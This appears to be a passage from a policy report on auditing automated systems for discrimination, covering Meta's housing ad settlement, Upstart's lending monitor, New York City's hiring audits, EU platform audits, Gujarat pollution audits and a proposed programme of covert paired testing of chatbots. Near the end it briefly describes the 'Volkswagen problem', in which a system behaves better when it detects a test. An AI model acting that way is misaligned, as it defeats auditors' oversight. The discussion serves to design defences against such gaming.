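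Meta had to bring only a certain share of ads below a fixed variance. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the results for May to August 2024. The results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the outside reviewer's fifth report.

| Measure | Target share of ads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
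| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, but the targets allowed a good deal of skew. The apartment ad in the example would meet the 10% threshold, even though Black users got 40% fewer impressions than their share of the eligible audience. Nearly a fifth of ads could miss that threshold for race without putting Meta in breach.

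#### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the outside reviewer and paid its fees. The settlement barred anyone who had already worked on the case for either side, and candidates had to disclose other work for Meta or the government in the past five years. If Guidehouse could not verify a report, Meta had to explain the failure and say how it would fix it. After two failures in a row, the parties could start a dispute process that might end in court.

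Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly on all eight measures, four for these ads and four for a group that included smaller ones. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, so the match doesn't show whether Meta counted its impressions correctly. Guidehouse also tested Meta's sampling and race estimates, but it used artificial data, which can't verify the real counts either. When it recalculated the results as if every ad with certain data problems had failed, Meta still passed.

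The settlement let Guidehouse request more information, and a judge would have resolved any dispute over a request. But Guidehouse could request only what it needed to verify that the targets were met, so it couldn't use these requests to investigate whether the targets were the right ones.

#### What outsiders found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system using only tools available to any advertiser. They bought pairs of identical real-world ads, one with the system applied and one without. The system reduced the variance, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. Guidehouse could not have found the higher cost, because Meta gave it no information about costs.

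Imana and colleagues also identified three weaknesses in the settlement's terms:

- The targets count impressions, so Meta could reduce a gap by showing the same few Black users an ad repeatedly.
- Meta could level down. If an ad had 6,000 impressions among men and 4,000 among women, cutting the men's figure to 4,000 would close the gap without showing the ad to one more woman.
- An ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets while leaving its largest advertisers alone.

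The terms allowed these things, but the researchers did not show that Meta had exempted large advertisers. They did measure the higher costs, which were avoidable. When the researchers divided an ad's budget among separate campaigns to balance its audience, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

An earlier settlement had also needed outside testing. In 2019 Meta agreed with the National Fair Housing Alliance to modify a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Piotr Sapiezynski and others tested the modified tool and found its audiences were still skewed. Under the 2022 settlement, Meta had to stop using the tool for housing ads.

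#### After the term ended

The settlement ran until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last of which was updated in December 2024. On a four-month schedule, about five more reports should have followed, so the page covers only about half of the monitoring.

It is unclear whether Meta kept the system running after the settlement expired. *Into the Unknown* (2026), published the month before, describes it as still in use. Meta had also voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads, which suggests it saw the system as more than a legal burden. In July 2026 Meta still required advertisers to label housing ads, according to ConductAtlas' *Special Ad Category Self-Identification*. The labels identify which ads the system should adjust, but they also trigger limits on targeting, so they don't prove that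 the adjustment continues. Outsiders could find out by repeating the paired ads.

Meta accepted a more powerful auditor two months later, when it settled with state governments over teenagers' use of social media. Both Meta and a committee of state attorneys general must approve the auditor, who can see raw data and internal documents, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will get summaries of the findings and that most of Meta's obligations last ten years. The audits last only five years, according to the privacy group EPIC, so Meta could spend the other five without an outside check.

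### Upstart's lending model

Upstart runs a platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, based partly on unusual information such as where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended a college that mainly served Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, and several senators wrote to the company.

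That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Two companies supplied the statistical expertise. Relman Colfax could examine the model and its underlying data, which no outside tester could have done by submitting loan applications.

#### What the monitor measured

The monitor first checked for proxies, which are variables that predict outcomes mainly because they reveal a protected characteristic. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, reports no evidence that individual variables were close proxies for race, national origin or sex. Some variables could predict whether a borrower was at least 62, but they did not seem useful to the model solely or largely for that reason. The method could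 not detect proxies that the model creates by combining variables, as machine learning models often do.

The monitor then divided a group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter. For example, if a lender approved 50% of White applicants and 43% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.86. The model's ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90.

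Black, Hispanic and female borrowers also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the monitor considered these gaps too small to matter in practice. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) oversimplified this finding by saying that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

Upstart called such approval gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Finding the gap was only the first step towards proving disparate impact, so the monitor searched for another model that would predict repayments about as well with a smaller gap. It found one that probably would have worked. But Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so the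 monitor recommended a procedure for future updates instead of that replacement.

#### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. It improved its tests for disparate impact before each model update and adopted the 0.90 threshold, but it rejected the monitor's rule for deciding when a fairer model is accurate enough.

Suppose the current model scores 80 for accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 78 to 82, and a fairer model scores 79. The monitor would accept the fairer model because 79 is within the range. Upstart would compare the two models directly and keep the current one if the fairer model reliably scored about a point lower.

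Upstart's comparison is better at detecting a small difference. Both models score the same applicants, so much of the random variation affects them equally and cancels out, as in a paired test. But the legal question is whether the alternative would serve the lender's business needs, and a loss of one point, even if reliably detected, might make no practical difference. The monitor found that its alternative predicted defaults about as well as Upstart's model, though Upstart also needs to predict which borrowers will repay early.

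Under the monitor's rule, a model that was acceptable one year could fail the next even if it cost the lender no more than before, because the range of uncertainty usually shrinks as a company collects more data. A limit on financial loss would address the legal question more directly. Some lenders already set a similar limit on the drop in performance, such as 5%. Upstart replied that it is not like a traditional bank, because its business depends on outside lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy.

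This disagreement matters for other companies too, because they train models to be as accurate as possible on a chosen measure, and a fairer alternative will often score slightly lower on it. If any measurable loss is enough to reject an alternative, a company can search for fairer models before every update and never adopt one. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

No court has decided the question, because the agreement gave the monitor no power to impose its recommendation. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved. By then Upstart had developed a new technique for finding fairer models. Citing the cost, it planned to use the technique only when the approval ratio fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally use an older method. The monitor did not validate the new technique before the monitorship ended.

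### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, but the employer or the software company chooses and pays the auditor.

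The main calculation is the impact ratio, which resembles Upstart's approval ratio. Suppose a program advances 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 800 female applicants:

men: 300 / 1,000 = 30%  
women: 200 / 800 = 25%  
impact ratio for women: 25 / 30 ≈ 0.83

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law does not cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.50 can publish it and keep using the tool, although publishing it may give a plaintiff useful evidence.

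An impact ratio also can't show whether the program treated similar applicants differently. The women in the example may have had less experience, or the program may have penalized them for being women. A paired test could distinguish between these explanations.

Employers can often rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, which can hide a problem at one of them. If one employer's settings advance 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.60. If nine other employers each advance 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the pooled rates for all ten are 41% for men and 39% for women, and the ratio is 0.95.

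#### How many employers complied?

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to job applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used automated tools at all, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing broke the law.

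Nearly all the posted audits had impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American employment law. This is weak evidence about hiring software in general, because an employer with a worse result could avoid publishing it by deciding that the law did not apply to its tool or by no longer using the tool.

The city has done little to check whether companies comply. New York State's comptroller reviewed its enforcement in December 2025 and criticized the responsible department for relying on complaints, of which it had received hardly any. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. A system that depends on complaints was unlikely to work, because job applicants are even less likely to notice a missing audit than renters are to notice a lie about a vacancy.

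### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the audit in the previous twelve months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

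The auditor gets much more access than Guidehouse had, including to internal data and premises, and the platform must answer its questions. For each obligation under the Act, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. A platform whose report is not fully positive has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain what it will do instead. It must later publish the audit, but can remove confidential information. The European Commission can then investigate and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

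Platforms published the first round of audits in late 2024. The audits cover duties ranging from complaint forms to the assessment of risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. An auditor can conclude that a platform has properly assessed such a risk without measuring how its software treats two matched users. The results are therefore more useful for judging a company's procedures than for estimating discrimination.

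### Which features went with usable findings?

The Upstart monitor produced the most useful findings because it could examine the actual model, was allowed to look for a better one, and explained its methods publicly. It found no evidence of close racial proxies, and this finding was more credible because the company's critics had helped choose the monitor. But the monitor had this access only because Upstart agreed to it, and few companies have done the same.

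Meta's settlement was stronger on enforcement. Numerical targets and the threat of court action led Meta to change how it delivered housing ads, and the outside test confirmed that the skew fell. Its weakness was that the same measures defined both Meta's duties and the reviewer's job. Independent researchers, who could choose their own questions, and not the reviewer, discovered that advertisers were paying for the change.

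New York's experience suggests that requiring employers to publish a standard number achieves little if nobody knows which employers the requirement covers. A public register of employers that use the tools would let outsiders see which audits are missing. The European audits avoid this problem because the Commission designates each platform by name.

Four arrangements are too few to show which feature affected the results, and they concerned very different systems. In each one, the company knew in advance that it would be audited, and a settlement, contract or law had already determined which company to examine. Open Communities did choose its own target when it sued the landlord Harbor Group over its leasing chatbot, but its later monitoring relied on Harbor's reports about real applicants. None of these arrangements pays a group to run covert paired tests on a company that nobody has accused,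 as fair housing testers routinely do.

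## What would a lasting programme of AI testing look like?

Suppose 500 landlords use the same tenant-screening chatbot. It asks renters about their income and household, then offers them a tour or turns them away. One developer built it, but each landlord can add instructions. Nobody has complained about it, and no settlement or contract lets an outsider inspect it. Fair housing groups regularly test landlords even when there is no complaint or right to inspect. A lasting programme would test the chatbot on the same basis, test it again after each update, and continue even when a company or a government wants it to stop.

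Most current proposals for AI auditing wouldn't create a lasting programme of outside testing, because they assume the company invites the auditor in. They are more useful for narrower questions, such as who should pay auditors and who should check their work.

### A right to an honest answer

A state legislature could model a law on section 804(d) of the Fair Housing Act, which gives "any person" a right to truthful information about whether a home is available. The law could bar companies from using automated systems that give people false information, or treat them worse, because of a protected characteristic. It could make both the developer and the deployer liable, and expressly let testers sue.

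If Congress passed the same law, testers would still have to show a concrete harm to sue in federal court. State courts don't have to follow Article III, so a state can let testers sue, and even groups that only run tests. Some states have similar standing rules, so the law should name both testers and these groups as eligible to sue.

Critics would point to Deborah Laufer's 600 lawsuits. If the law awarded $1,000 for each failed test, an auditor with a script could run a thousand tests and claim $1 million for one fault. The law could prevent this by awarding damages for each fault instead of each test, and by giving the company a few weeks to repair the fault before a testing group can sue.

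An auditor could also send her evidence to the state attorney general, who can usually sue without an injured tester. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two California bills on companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. The bills would require independent auditors to send child safety reports to the attorney general, and each had passed one chamber by early August. But an attorney general can ignore a report, so this route works better alongside private lawsuits than in place of them.

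A regulator could run the tests itself or hire groups to run them. It could also demand the company's records, which a private tester can't do before suing. However, Raji and colleagues doubt that government agencies will soon have the staff and expertise to inspect AI systems on a large scale. Agencies are also easy to discourage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission dropped its testing pilot in return for a larger budget. Multi-year contracts with several outside groups would give testers some security when an agency's priorities change.

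### Money that one official can't cut off

An annual appropriation is the simplest way to start, but FHIP shows how easily an administration can delay or redirect the money. A levy on developers or deployers would be harder to cut off. If a testing team cost $600,000 a year and could cover ten products, testing would cost $60,000 a year per product, or $120 for each of 500 landlords using the chatbot. Landlords would probably pass this very small cost on to renters.

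In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also suggest that insurers or business customers could pay for the audits. An insurer that covers discrimination claims has good reason to want accurate results, though it might prefer to keep them private. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one method yet, because there is little evidence about which works best.

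A levy doesn't fully protect a testing programme from politics. California will charge AI auditors a registration fee, but the state agency can spend the money only when the Legislature appropriates it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The programme would be safer if it could spend its levy without a yearly vote. Legislators could reasonably object to a budget that nobody reviews, and a full review every five years might satisfy them.

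Other sources can supplement a levy but probably can't replace it. Income from settlements and lawyers' fees is unpredictable, and the $85,000 that Tenant Turner paid would cover only about seven weeks of the team's work. An endowment would be steadier, but at a 4% annual payout the team would need $15 million. A foundation or a very large settlement might provide that, though a donor with shares in AI companies would create a conflict of interest.

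Auditors should also avoid relying on favours from the companies they examine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models while investigating an incident involving one of them. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI provided the credits free. Chatbot tests cost far less, but an auditor who depends on free credits has to stop testing when the company withdraws them.

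### Factory audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any firm that filed inaccurate reports.

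In practice, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one could cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for four changes:

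- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the factory had no control over the fee.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees for each audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

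Under the old system, auditors falsely reported in 29% of cases that emissions were within the limit. The new system reduced such reports by 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't account for all of the improvement. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories cut it most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

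The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without the rechecks, a factory could pay its assigned auditor on the side, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract more business if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

Similar problems occur in other industries when the customer chooses the inspector. Raji and colleagues cite research in which car owners were less likely to return to emissions testing stations that had failed their cars.

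Gujarat's auditors were filing false reports even though the state already had certification and limits on repeat business. This is the most worrying detail for AI, because proposals for AI audits often include such safeguards, and they may achieve little if companies still choose and pay their auditors. The effect on pollution might be harder to reproduce, because Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off. An accurate report about a chatbot will change less if no comparable penalty follows.

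Random assignment suits audits that the law requires, but not a group that chooses its own targets, as a fair housing group does. Such a group may have the opposite bias, because a finding of discrimination can bring it publicity or a settlement. Rechecking would guard against that too, and it is easier with software than with factories because a second group can send new matched inquiries to the same chatbot within days. The fund should pay both groups the same amount whatever they find.

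### Who may test, and what they owe the company

Testers need common standards because trained people can judge the same facts differently. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a state licence, and would open accreditation to public interest groups, law firms and journalists.

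Accreditation becomes dangerous if only accredited testers may test, because whoever controls the list can exclude critics. From 2029, California will bar unregistered people from conducting a "covered" AI audit, so the definition of that term matters. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft defined it as an audit that a state law requires from an independent third party, which would not restrict uninvited testers. A second law, signed on the same day, uses the term for audits of a company's internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. A paired test from outside probably isn't one of those either, but a company might argue that it is. An explicit exemption for testers who take no money from the company they test would remove the doubt.

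Rules on conflicts of interest are less controversial. California will forbid registered auditors to seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company. They note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's income. A group that sues companies should have to disclose its lawsuits when it publishes test results.

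Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft report and put its objections on record. This is fair, but in a covert test the auditor should finish her retest before she shows the company the draft, because a company that knows about a finding can change the chatbot before anyone confirms it. The company should then have a few weeks to respond. The auditor should also keep some names and questions in reserve to check later whether a repair works beyond the examples the company has seen.

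### Protecting companies that test themselves

A developer may avoid running paired tests on its own chatbot because a bad result could become evidence against it. Congress addressed this problem for lenders in 1996. A lender that voluntarily tests itself can withhold the results from regulators and from people who sue it under the federal fair lending laws, as long as it corrects any likely violation.

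HUD (1997) wrote the self-testing rule for home loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* is the matching rule for credit in general. Both rules cover tests with matched pairs of fictitious applicants. The test has to produce new information, so a lender that only reanalyses its old loan files gets no protection.

If a self-test shows that one branch probably offers White customers better loans than Black customers, the lender must find the cause and extent of the problem and take reasonable steps to fix it, such as changing the branch's policies and retraining its staff. It doesn't have to compensate the testers or search old files for customers who got the same treatment, although those customers can still sue.

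The privilege has other limits. The lender may have to reveal that it ran a test, when it did so and what method it used. It loses the privilege if it uses the results to defend itself. If a court finds a violation or the lender admits one, the results can help determine the penalty. The privilege generally doesn't apply to lawsuits brought only under state law.

Lenders wanted the privilege to cover reviews of existing loan files as well. HUD refused, partly because 78% of the large institutions in a 1994 survey were already doing such reviews without the privilege. Civil rights groups worried that plaintiffs would have to fight over every claim of privilege, which would make lawsuits longer and more expensive.

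The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) limit the housing rule to people who make home loans, so neither landlords nor the chatbot's developer can use it. Extending the privilege to them seems reasonable as long as they must still correct the problems they find, but it might not change much. Workday has already persuaded a judge that attorney-client privilege covers its bias-testing data, and that privilege doesn't require a company to correct anything. The lending rules also let a lender claim both privileges. A legislature that wanted to encourage corrections would have to limit the use of attorney-client privilege for routine bias tests, which companies and their lawyers would fight.

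The privilege also covers tests that a lender authorizes an outsider to run. If a new law did the same, a developer could hire one of its critics to test its chatbot and then keep the results secret. Groups that want to publish should therefore refuse such contracts.

### Which proposals allow uninvited tests?

Raji and colleagues come closest to the fair housing model. They propose a board to oversee auditors, like the one Congress created for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditors, or a central fund would pay them, and approved outsiders could get access to systems whose owners hadn't invited them. A national database would collect reports of harm, and a register would make at least a summary of every audit available. Raji and colleagues do not specify which of these should be law, so a legislature would still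 have to decide the powers and the budget.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see much more of a company, including its internal records and staff. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that could rule out serious deception by the company. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the system changed significantly, which would avoid the main weakness of a yearly certificate. These audits happen under contract, but they also recommend safe harbours for outsiders who test in good faith.

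California has adopted a more modest version. By January 2028 a state agency must set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). No company has to hire one, and those that do may pay it as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from the system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The ban on payment by result helps, but an auditor who wants more clients still has a reason to be lenient.

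Other states are considering the same model. Virginia has ordered a study of it and Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom (2026), an organization that promotes the model. A bill introduced in the Ohio Legislature would license verification organizations.

In Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required assessments of companies' systems and given the Federal Trade Commission 75 more staff. It specified in detail what the companies should document, but it relied on them to do the assessments themselves.

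| Proposal | Who would choose the auditor | Who would pay | Would it allow uninvited tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | A regulator or accreditation body | Preferably a central fund | Yes, with access for approved outsiders |
| Brundage and colleagues | Usually the company, at first | The company or donors, until a better method exists | Only through a separate safe harbour |
| California's SB 813 | The company | Usually the company | It neither bans nor protects them |
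| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 | The company assesses itself | The company | It made no provision for them |
| Self-test privilege | The lender | The lender | It doesn't apply to them |

### Five hundred landlords, two faults

Suppose the chatbot in the opening example has two faults. For all 500 landlords, it offers tours to renters with typically Black names 3 percentage points less often than to renters with typically White names. Five of the landlords have also instructed it to turn away families with children, which the Fair Housing Act generally forbids.

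An outside group could send each of the 500 landlords two matched pairs that differ in race. The total of 1,000 pairs is more than the 660 or so that an anytime-valid test would typically need to detect a gap of this size. The group could also send each landlord two pairs in which one household is two adults and the other is an adult and a child. The five landlords who refuse families with children would raise the average gap by only 1 percentage point, so the group would also have to check each landlord's results, which would show that these five refused the family both times.

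An auditor with access could find the five landlords much faster by reading the landlords' instructions. She could also run thousands of applications through a copy of the chatbot to investigate the racial gap. But under California's law the developer doesn't have to hire her. If it does, it could ask her to examine only the default settings, in which case she would miss them. A frontier AI audit would probably miss the five landlords too, because it examines the company behind the underlying model and not the landlords who use it.

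The most practical approach is probably to begin with covert tests and give auditors a right to inspect the settings once they confirm a gap. Companies with no sign of trouble would face little burden, and a company couldn't escape testing by declining an audit. A levy could pay for the tests, and a second group could recheck a fifth of them, as in Gujarat. The auditor would send confirmed findings to the attorney general, and testers who got false answers could sue in state court.

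#### Cost and false accusations

The two sets of tests require 4,000 conversations, which software can easily run as long as the landlords' staff don't have to answer. But looking for a 3-point gap at each landlord separately would take about 660 pairs per landlord, or 330,000 pairs in all, which is more than the programme could run. Passing two pairs shows only that a landlord doesn't have a blanket ban, so the group shouldn't certify him as fair.

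Chance will also make some honest landlords appear to discriminate. Suppose one pair in ten comes out uneven by chance, favouring each household equally often. About 48 of the 495 landlords who accept families would then favour the childless household in at least one of two pairs, and the group would wrongly accuse them if it published their names.

The programme should send five new pairs to every landlord with an uneven result. A landlord who bans families would fail all five. If the pairs are independent, an honest landlord would fail all five in about one in three million retests. Retesting can't remove every mistake, because the test itself may be flawed. For example, the chatbot may misread a message. The company therefore still needs a chance to respond.

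#### Repairs that only pass the test

A developer could still repair only what the auditors test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss a more deliberate version of this, the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Even people who aren't cheating behave better when they expect an inspection. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods.

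Covert tests with new questions each time are the best defence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company should promise not to train its models on the tests it does know about. Auditors could also plant distinctive text in the test material to help them detect later whether the company had broken its promise.

#### Harms that pairs can't show

Because paired tests miss most disparate impact, a programme that publishes mostly paired results might give renters and regulators false confidence. Raji and colleagues describe a similar problem with restaurant grades, where assigning grades took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards. Critics have also accused companies such as Facebook of concentrating on easily measured fairness problems while neglecting privacy and misinformation.

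For this reason, the programme could spend a third of its budget on comparing what happens to real applicants instead of on paired tests. Each report could also state which harms the auditors did not test for. The programme should choose some targets at random rather than rely only on complaints. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems to city hotlines, and the same may be true of renters whom a chatbot turns away.
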